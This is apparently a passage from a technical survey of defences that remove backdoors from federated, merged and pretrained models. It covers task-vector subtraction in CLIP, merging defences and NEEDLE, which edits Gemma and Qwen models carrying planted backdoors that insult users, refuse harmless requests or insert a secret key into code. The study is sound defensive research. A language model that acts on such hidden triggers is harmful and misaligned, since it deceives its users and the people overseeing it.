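The standard is clear because it describes a model that the server could train. A server that wants to keep the useful part of an attacker's contribution must first decide which part is useful, and without trusted examples of sevens it can't check that what the attacker labels a seven really is a seven.

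Retraining the model with only honest clients also removes the effects of attacks that nobody has found. If an attacker planted two backdoors and the server knows of only one, Method B might keep the second, and a test for the first would not reveal it.

Erasing a client's contribution often removes little useful knowledge, because only knowledge that no other client can supply has to be lost. In a test in *Federated Unlearning in the Wild* (2025), retraining left accuracy above 96% on a class that other clients also had. A cruder method that edited the model reduced accuracy on that class to 0% and overall accuracy by 7%. *QuickDrop* (2023) likewise reports that a model still classified some of a removed client's CIFAR-10 images correctly after unlearning.

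These are good reasons to use the standard when a server knows little about the attacker's data, but they are weaker when the server has trusted examples of the exclusive class and can test the model on them. The server could then compare the model's attack success rate and its performance on the other classes with those of the retrained model, and report performance on the exclusive class separately.

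In practice, researchers check the standard with a few accuracy figures, but two models can match on those and still differ elsewhere. Matching attack success alone therefore doesn't show that a client's influence has gone. FedUP brought attack success close to the retrained level, but in the false-alarm test it left the model 10 points more accurate on the excluded client's images than on new ones.

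### How long a departed client's influence lasts

If a client's influence faded quickly on its own, unlearning would hardly be necessary, and GPD could not keep much of an attacker's knowledge. *Federated Unlearning* tested whether influence fades this way, using the 500-client simulation described earlier. Each client had about 100 CIFAR-100 images, and the one that left halfway through would have taken part about twice before leaving.

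The client's influence lasted until the end of training when data was spread evenly across clients, but faded within a few rounds when the data was heterogeneous. In the heterogeneous case, the model's predictions on the client's images were then about the same as those of a model trained without that client. The survey concludes that waiting for a client's influence to fade is not a reliable way to unlearn it, though waiting can help when clients differ a lot and each takes part rarely.

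These tests measured the model's performance on the client's own training images, which isn't the same as the model's knowledge of a class. In a related test with 100 clients and heterogeneous data, the model scored 94.60% on one client's training images if that client took part and 67.34% if it didn't. Test accuracy was about 71% either way. The model had mostly learned that client's particular images from its participation, and other clients had images of the same classes.

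Backdoors also fade faster with heterogeneous data. Romandini and colleagues excluded the attackers without zeroing any weights and let the benign clients train for ten rounds. Attack success fell, and fell further when the data was heterogeneous, but it stayed above the retrained model's level. So heterogeneity seems to speed up the forgetting of both honest data and poison. Neither experiment measured both in the same run, so the results don't support Li, Miao and colleagues' expectation that the harmful part fades first.

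The evidence suggests that a model quickly forgets a class that only one client holds. When Wei and colleagues gave each client a class of its own, further training by the remaining clients alone made the model forget the client that left. GPD's 28.35% accuracy on ones was measured after a fairly short run, so it may fall with longer training.

Chen and colleagues found an exception when they froze the later layers of the MNIST network, reset the early layers to random values and had the remaining clients retrain only those. The model still scored 96.97% on the departed client's digit, although the new early layers had never been trained on it. When they retrained the later layers instead, the score was 0%. Freezing the later layers kept the remaining clients from lowering the weights for the missing digit, and the features they learned from the other nine digits were apparently good enough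 to recognise it.

Freezing may work less well on harder images. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, after unlearning with methods that changed only the early layers, accuracy on the departed client's data ranged from 0.9% to 71.8%. None of these studies gave a malicious client a class that no other client had, so nobody has measured how much of an attack freezing would preserve. If the attacker's false labels had also shaped the frozen layers, much of the harm would probably survive along with the model's knowledge of the digit.

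## Subtracting a backdoor from a model's weights

FedUP and FAUN remove a client's influence, which tends to also remove knowledge that only that client had. If a backdoor had its own direction in the model's weights, a defender could subtract that direction and keep everything else the attacker taught the model. Experiments on large pretrained models have come fairly close to this. In one set of tests, subtraction cut attack success from over 90% to 2% or less and kept more than half of the accuracy that the poisoned training had added. But subtraction works best when the defender has examples of the trigger, and in language models a similar removal weakened the refusal of harmful requests.

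### Task vectors

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after training on a task and its weights before:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\tau$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets how much of the vector to add, and a negative $\alpha$ subtracts it. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the idea. Adding several task vectors produced one model that did well on all the tasks, and subtracting a vector made a model forget a task or write less toxic text, with little effect on its other abilities. A client's update, $w_k - w$, is also a task vector, though it covers only a short stretch of training.

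*Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) treats a backdoor attack as a task. The researchers train one model on clean data and another with a backdoor, then subtract the first model's weights from the second's. When they added the resulting vector to a clean model, attack success rose sharply and accuracy stayed about the same. A defender can't calculate this vector because that requires a clean version of the attacker's model, which nobody has. For unknown triggers, Pawlak and colleagues propose subtracting a substitute vector, made by training a backdoor with a plain white square as the trigger. They expect this to work because the strongest attacks on merged models produce similar vectors.

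### Perpendicular and overlapping directions

Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0. Its clean skill depends on the first weight and its backdoor on the second. Clean training moves the weights by (4, 0) and the backdoor moves them by (0, 3), so the poisoned model ends at (4, 3). The two directions are perpendicular, and subtracting (0, 3) leaves the model at (4, 0) with no loss of clean skill.

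Suppose that learning the backdoor also involves the first weight, and the defender estimates the backdoor vector as (2, 3). Subtracting it from (4, 3) gives (2, 0), which removes the backdoor and half the clean skill. Subtracting half the vector gives (3, 1.5), so the model keeps three quarters of its clean skill but also half the backdoor.

Subtracting a backdoor doesn't always damage useful knowledge stored in the same weights. If the attack had added (2, 3) to a clean model with weights (4, 0), the poisoned model would have weights (6, 3), and subtracting (2, 3) would restore the clean model exactly. The defender loses useful knowledge by subtracting more from a shared weight than the attack added, and defenders rarely know that amount.

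Real networks are also nonlinear. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that adding task vectors relies on the tasks occupying nearly perpendicular parts of weight space, and that combined vectors can interact in ways linear algebra doesn't predict. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) compared ordinary models with linear approximations of them. The approximations were better at forgetting a task by subtraction but less accurate after addition, so linearity explains only part of why this arithmetic works.

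### Estimating the trigger vector

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, tested whether backdoors are separate from clean skills in CLIP, a model trained on captioned photos that classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. Their hypothesis is that the poisoned training consists of a clean vector $\tau_c$ and a trigger vector $\tau_t$ for which

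$$f(x;\, \theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_c\tau_c + \alpha_t\tau_t) = \begin{cases} f(x;\, \theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_c\tau_c) & \text{if } x \text{ is a clean image} \\ f(x;\, \theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \text{ has the trigger}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the model's output and $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model. On clean images the model should behave as if the trigger vector were absent, and on triggered images as if the clean vector were absent. This property, called weight disentanglement, constrains the model's outputs, so the vectors don't have to be perpendicular.

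To estimate the trigger vector, the defender makes the backdoor stronger. Starting from the poisoned model $\theta_b$, the defender trains it further on a small set of triggered images, all with the attacker's label, to get $\theta_{b+t}$. The change in the weights is the estimate, which the defender then subtracts from the poisoned model:

$$\hat\tau_t = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b, \qquad \hat\theta_c = \theta_b - \alpha\hat\tau_t$$

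A small validation set helps to choose $\alpha$. Abdelraheem and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to get the triggered examples wrong. One or two passes over the data worked about as well as subtraction, but more passes often made accuracy collapse.

In their main tests, they poisoned 3% of the training images and used 2,000 triggered images to estimate the vector. The triggers were a small patch of noise, faint noise over the whole image and a slight warping. SUN397 is a collection of photographed scenes. The last column below is calculated from their results and gives the share of the accuracy gained in training that the subtraction removed. All figures are in per cent:

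| Data and trigger | Accuracy: pretrained / poisoned / cleaned | Attack success: before / after | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397, patch | 61.5 / 74.4 / 70.7 | 91.4 / 1.3 | 29 |
| SUN397, noise | 61.5 / 74.7 / 73.4 | 99.9 / 0.0 | 10 |
| SUN397, warping | 61.5 / 74.7 / 73.3 | 99.6 / 0.0 | 11 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 62.5 / 88.8 / 85.6 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100, noise | 62.5 / 88.7 / 85.2 | 100.0 / 0.2 | 13 |
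| CIFAR-100, warping | 62.5 / 88.7 / 87.6 | 99.7 / 0.0 | 4 |
| ImageNet, patch | 59.6 / 67.2 / 63.9 | 93.6 / 2.0 | 44 |
| ImageNet, noise | 59.6 / 67.5 / 66.1 | 99.9 / 0.0 | 18 |
| ImageNet, warping | 59.6 / 67.6 / 65.8 | 99.9 / 0.0 | 23 |

Abdelraheem and colleagues report that the cleaned models kept about 96% of their accuracy on average. This figure is generous, because CLIP had most of that accuracy before the poisoned training began. Subtraction lost between 4% and 44% of the accuracy that the training added. Going back to the pretrained model would lose all of that gain, so subtraction was clearly better in every test.

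Much of the lost accuracy may be on the attacker's target class, because the defender makes the trigger vector by training the model to label every example as that class, then subtracts the vector. In CIFAR-100 the target was "orange", and forgetting oranges completely would lower average accuracy by only one point.

Abdelraheem and colleagues also tested the hypothesis directly by comparing the answers of models with one vector to those of models with both. They defined the clean vector as what remained after subtracting the trigger vector, so the comparison on clean images largely repeats the earlier finding that subtraction leaves most answers unchanged. The new finding comes from triggered images, where the trigger vector produces much the same answers without the clean training.

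A trigger vector from one dataset often worked on another. Subtracting the ImageNet vector for the patch trigger cut the same patch's success on SUN397 from 91.2% to 1.0%, although the target label was different. With the noise trigger, attack success on SUN397 fell to 5.1%, but accuracy fell from 74.8% to 62.9%, barely above the pretrained model's 61.5%. Subtracting the transferred vector therefore removed almost all the accuracy gained in training.

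### Reconstructed triggers

In a larger test, Abdelraheem and colleagues trained all of CLIP on 500,000 captioned images, 1,500 of which they had poisoned so that the model would associate the trigger with "banana". To cover defenders who don't know the trigger, they used DECREE, which searches for a small pattern that makes the model encode different images similarly. They then used the pattern it found to estimate the vector.

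The real backdoor kept getting weaker even after the reconstructed trigger had stopped working. They therefore went on increasing $\alpha$ for a while, as long as accuracy stayed above 90% of its starting value. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and attack success, in per cent, and includes CleanCLIP, a defence that trains the model further on 100,000 clean examples:

| Trigger | Poisoned | CleanCLIP | Subtraction, known trigger | Subtraction, reconstructed trigger |
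|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 61.7 / 84.5 | 51.4 / 4.1 | 59.3 / 0.4 | 60.3 / 0.3 |
| Noise | 61.4 / 99.7 | 51.0 / 0.1 | 60.5 / 0.1 | 55.6 / 0.9 |
| Warping | 61.3 / 93.1 | 51.1 / 0.0 | 60.1 / 0.1 | 56.9 / 0.6 |

Subtraction did much less damage than CleanCLIP, even with a reconstructed trigger. But the original CLIP, which had no backdoor, scored 63.3% on the same test, so going back to it would have beaten every method in the table. The results are good evidence that subtraction preserves knowledge from pretraining. They don't show whether it would also preserve knowledge from the attacker, because the poisoned training had added nothing this test could measure.

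Reconstruction also fails for some triggers. DECREE did not detect BadCLIP, an attack that optimises its patch against the model. With a larger CLIP model, subtraction based on the reconstructed patch left attack success at 15.3%. For a faint striped trigger, the reconstructed pattern made the poisoned model answer "television", but a clean CLIP gave the same answer. Abdelraheem and colleagues found the real target, "banana", only by comparing the two models' scores, which requires a trustworthy copy of the original model.

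### Merging models that bring both a skill and a backdoor

In model merging, several people train copies of one pretrained model on different tasks, and someone else combines the task vectors. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) merged six CLIP models, some of which carried backdoors. Each task had one contributor, so a malicious contributor resembles a federated learning client that is the only one with data for a particular class.

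Yang and colleagues' method, defence-aware merging, searches for a single small change to the images that disturbs the models' predictions much as a trigger would. It then finds the weights most sensitive to that change and resets them to their pretrained values. It needs test images but no labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the reset also discards some weights useful for the tasks.

The next table shows their test with four malicious contributors. Cars is a set of car photos sorted by model, and RESISC45 and EuroSAT contain satellite images. AdaMerging is an ordinary merging method that learns how much of each model's change to use in each layer. The figures are accuracy / attack success, in per cent:

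| Task | Attacker's model | AdaMerging | Defence-aware merging | Clean model for that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.5 / 98.6 | 98.3 / 19.7 | 98.5 / 18.5 | 99.6 / 20.8 |
| Cars | 64.0 / 99.6 | 73.6 / 2.2 | 74.4 / 2.4 | 78.1 / 2.4 |
| RESISC45 | 89.0 / 98.4 | 87.2 / 52.3 | 87.1 / 32.3 | 95.3 / 42.1 |
| EuroSAT | 94.9 / 100.0 | 91.3 / 92.3 | 91.0 / 82.6 | 99.1 / 24.4 |

On the first three tasks, the merged model had most of the skill, and the attack succeeded no more often than it did against a clean model. The rates in the last column are high because the triggers disturb even clean models. On Cars, the merged model was ten points more accurate than the attacker's own model, probably because merging also reduced the damage the backdoor had done to ordinary accuracy. The method clearly failed on EuroSAT, where the backdoor still worked on 82.6% of images.

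AdaMerging without any defence did nearly as well on MNIST and Cars, so merging itself removed those backdoors. The defence mattered more on RESISC45, where it cut attack success by another 20 points. In a test with two attackers, leaving out the part of the defence that targets backdoors slightly raised both average attack success, from 35.8% to 37.7%, and average accuracy, from 85.2% to 85.9%.

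The attackers also affected a task that an honest contributor had trained. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the attack success rate was 36.2% for the honest contributor's model and 57.6% after defence-aware merging. Yang and colleagues explain that a backdoor in weights shared by several tasks can spread to all of those tasks.

These tests did not include a merge without the attackers' models. The original CLIP can already classify some satellite images and cars, so the table overstates how much of the merged model's skill came from the attackers. Even so, the tests come closer than most federated experiments to measuring whether a defence can keep a skill that a malicious participant contributed.

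### A backdoor that overlaps with refusal

In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) found a language-model backdoor that was not separate from a behaviour worth keeping. They planted backdoors in a Gemma model and a Qwen model, each with about four billion parameters. The trigger was either the word "BadMagic" or a line giving the current year. It made the model insult the user, refuse a harmless request or insert a secret key into computer code.

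They look for the backdoor in a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. At each layer, they subtract the average activations for ordinary responses from the average for triggered ones, which gives a backdoor direction $b$. Plain removal then changes the layer's output weights so that it can no longer add anything in that direction.

In Gemma with the insult backdoor, plain removal cut attack success from 100% to 5.5% but also raised the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful response by 14 percentage points. The backdoor direction overlapped with directions that control refusal, and comparing it with only the main refusal direction would have missed much of the overlap. For the insult attacks, its cosine similarity with that direction was 0.11 in Gemma and 0.29 in Qwen, but its similarity with a space of four refusal directions was 0.40 and 0.59. A random direction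 in a model of this size would score only a few hundredths.

The method they propose, NEEDLE, removes the backdoor using only the part of $b$ that lies outside the refusal directions. If the columns of $R$ are those four directions and $W$ is a layer's weight matrix, then

$$u = (I - RR^{\top})\,b, \qquad W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2}$$

For example, suppose a layer's output is (4, 3), where the first number measures refusal, and the backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8). The output's component along that direction is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. Plain removal subtracts 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (1.12, −0.84) and reduces refusal from 4 to 1.12. NEEDLE changes only the second number, which gives (4, −3). This also removes the component along the backdoor direction, since 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, but keeps refusal at 4.

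Protecting refusal requires a larger change, here 6 instead of 4.8, and the change grows with the overlap. At a cosine of 0.86, which Kim and colleagues measured in Qwen for the backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, the change is about twice as large as in plain removal. If the two directions coincided, $u$ would be zero and no such edit would exist.

Editing one layer also alters what later layers receive, so refusal can drift even though each edit leaves it alone. NEEDLE therefore works through the layers in order. After each edit it measures the drift, then adds a second small change, fitted by regression, that corrects the drift without restoring the backdoor. These are the results for the insult backdoor in Gemma:

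| Version | Attack success (%) | Rise in harmful responses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 5.5 | 14.0 |
| One refusal direction protected | 2.0 | 11.6 |
| Four protected, no correction for drift | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Full method | 3.0 | 5.8 |

Protecting four directions instead of one made the biggest difference. The drift correction accounts for less than one point, or about seven of the 749 harmful prompts in the test, so it may not matter much here. The full method does not completely prevent the loss of safety.

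Averaged over all six attacks, NEEDLE cut attack success from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen. The models lost less than 1% of their performance on general benchmarks. Harmful responses rose by an average of 4.0 points in Gemma and fell by 3.7 in Qwen, but the fall in Qwen comes from a single attack, where harmful responses dropped by 28.5 points. Over the other five attacks, they rose by an average of 1.2 points.

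Further training on 100 clean examples was a much weaker defence, leaving average attack success at 69% in Gemma and 65% in Qwen. This is some evidence against relying on training with clean data to remove a backdoor, though 100 examples is very little data.

NEEDLE was least effective against the backdoor that makes a model refuse harmless requests, with attack success still at 11.5% and 15.5% in Qwen. The defender wants the model to keep its ability to refuse, and the attack only makes it refuse in the wrong circumstances. Kim and colleagues assume that the defender already knows the trigger, so another method would have to find it first.

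### Triggers that resist removal

*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) removes backdoors without knowing the trigger or the target class. It uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights trained while the model's own weights stay fixed. For each class, it trains an adapter to favour that class and measures the change this requires. A small change that lines up well with the existing weights suggests that the model already contains a shortcut to the class.

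They then try to reconstruct a trigger for the suspected class. If the trigger is compact, they train the adapter on images that contain it, paired with their true labels. If it covers much of the image, they train the model briefly on clean images instead.

When they had identified the right class, the median attack success after removal was 9.7%, but the mean was 19.9% because a minority of backdoors survived. The surviving backdoors were not all of one type. Attack success for faint patterns over the whole image fell to 3.2% on road signs, but was 48.5% for similar patterns on MNIST. On CIFAR-100, attack success for small patches averaged 46.1% and varied widely between networks.

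The hardest attack to locate was Narcissus, which adds a faint pattern to images of the target class but leaves every label correct, so there is no mislabelled class to reveal the shortcut. When Arazzi and Nocera were told the target class, they cut attack success on CIFAR-10 from about 100% to between 0% and 8.7%. Accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points in three convolutional networks and by 14 points in a vision transformer. When they were not told, the right class was missing from their candidates for VGG-19, one of the convolutional networks, so the backdoor still worked 76.2% of the time.

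For the other networks, they picked the right candidate by checking which removal made the attack fail. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to reconstruct it to run this check, so the results may be optimistic. The same problem arises with a full-image trigger that they designed to evade detection. During removal, its success rate swung between 0% and 100% from one pass over the data to the next, so a defender would need a way to tell when to stop.

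The adapters also wrongly flagged 12 of 48 clean models, and the unnecessary repairs lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on average. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the candidates included the true target in only 42% of cases, compared with 96% at a rate of 20%.

### From a finished model to federated rounds

In all these experiments, the defender has a complete model and can test it, edit it and start again if the edit goes wrong. The defender also has either the trigger or clean images that can be used to look for it. A federated server may have neither the trigger nor clean images, but it has the shared model. After the last round, it could subtract a trigger vector from that model without knowing which client planted the backdoor. Subtracting earlier would be less useful while the attacker is still taking part, since the next poisoned update could restore the backdoor.

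How well subtraction works may depend heavily on pretraining. Abdelraheem and colleagues cite earlier evidence that weight disentanglement grows with the size of the model and its training data, and their larger version of CLIP lost less accuracy than the smaller one. Many federated experiments train small networks from random weights, and clean skills and backdoors may be much harder to separate in those networks. Subtraction would be more promising in a federation that fine-tunes a large public model.

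Suppose an attacker in such a federation has all the sevens, labels them correctly and adds a trigger to some of its other images. The disentanglement equation treats sevens without the trigger as clean images, so subtracting the trigger vector should leave the model's knowledge of them mostly intact. Nobody has tested this with a class that only the attacker has. A test would mainly require measuring accuracy on sevens before and after the subtraction, and comparing both results with the accuracy of a model fine-tuned by the honest clients alone.

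If the attacker labels its sevens as ones, the sevens themselves are the trigger. A defender with some sevens could estimate the vector for "sevens are ones" and subtract it. This might stop the model from answering "one", but it would not teach the model to answer "seven". CLIP might then fall back on its pretraining, which already lets it compare an image with a description of a seven. A network that the clients had trained from scratch would have no such earlier knowledge.
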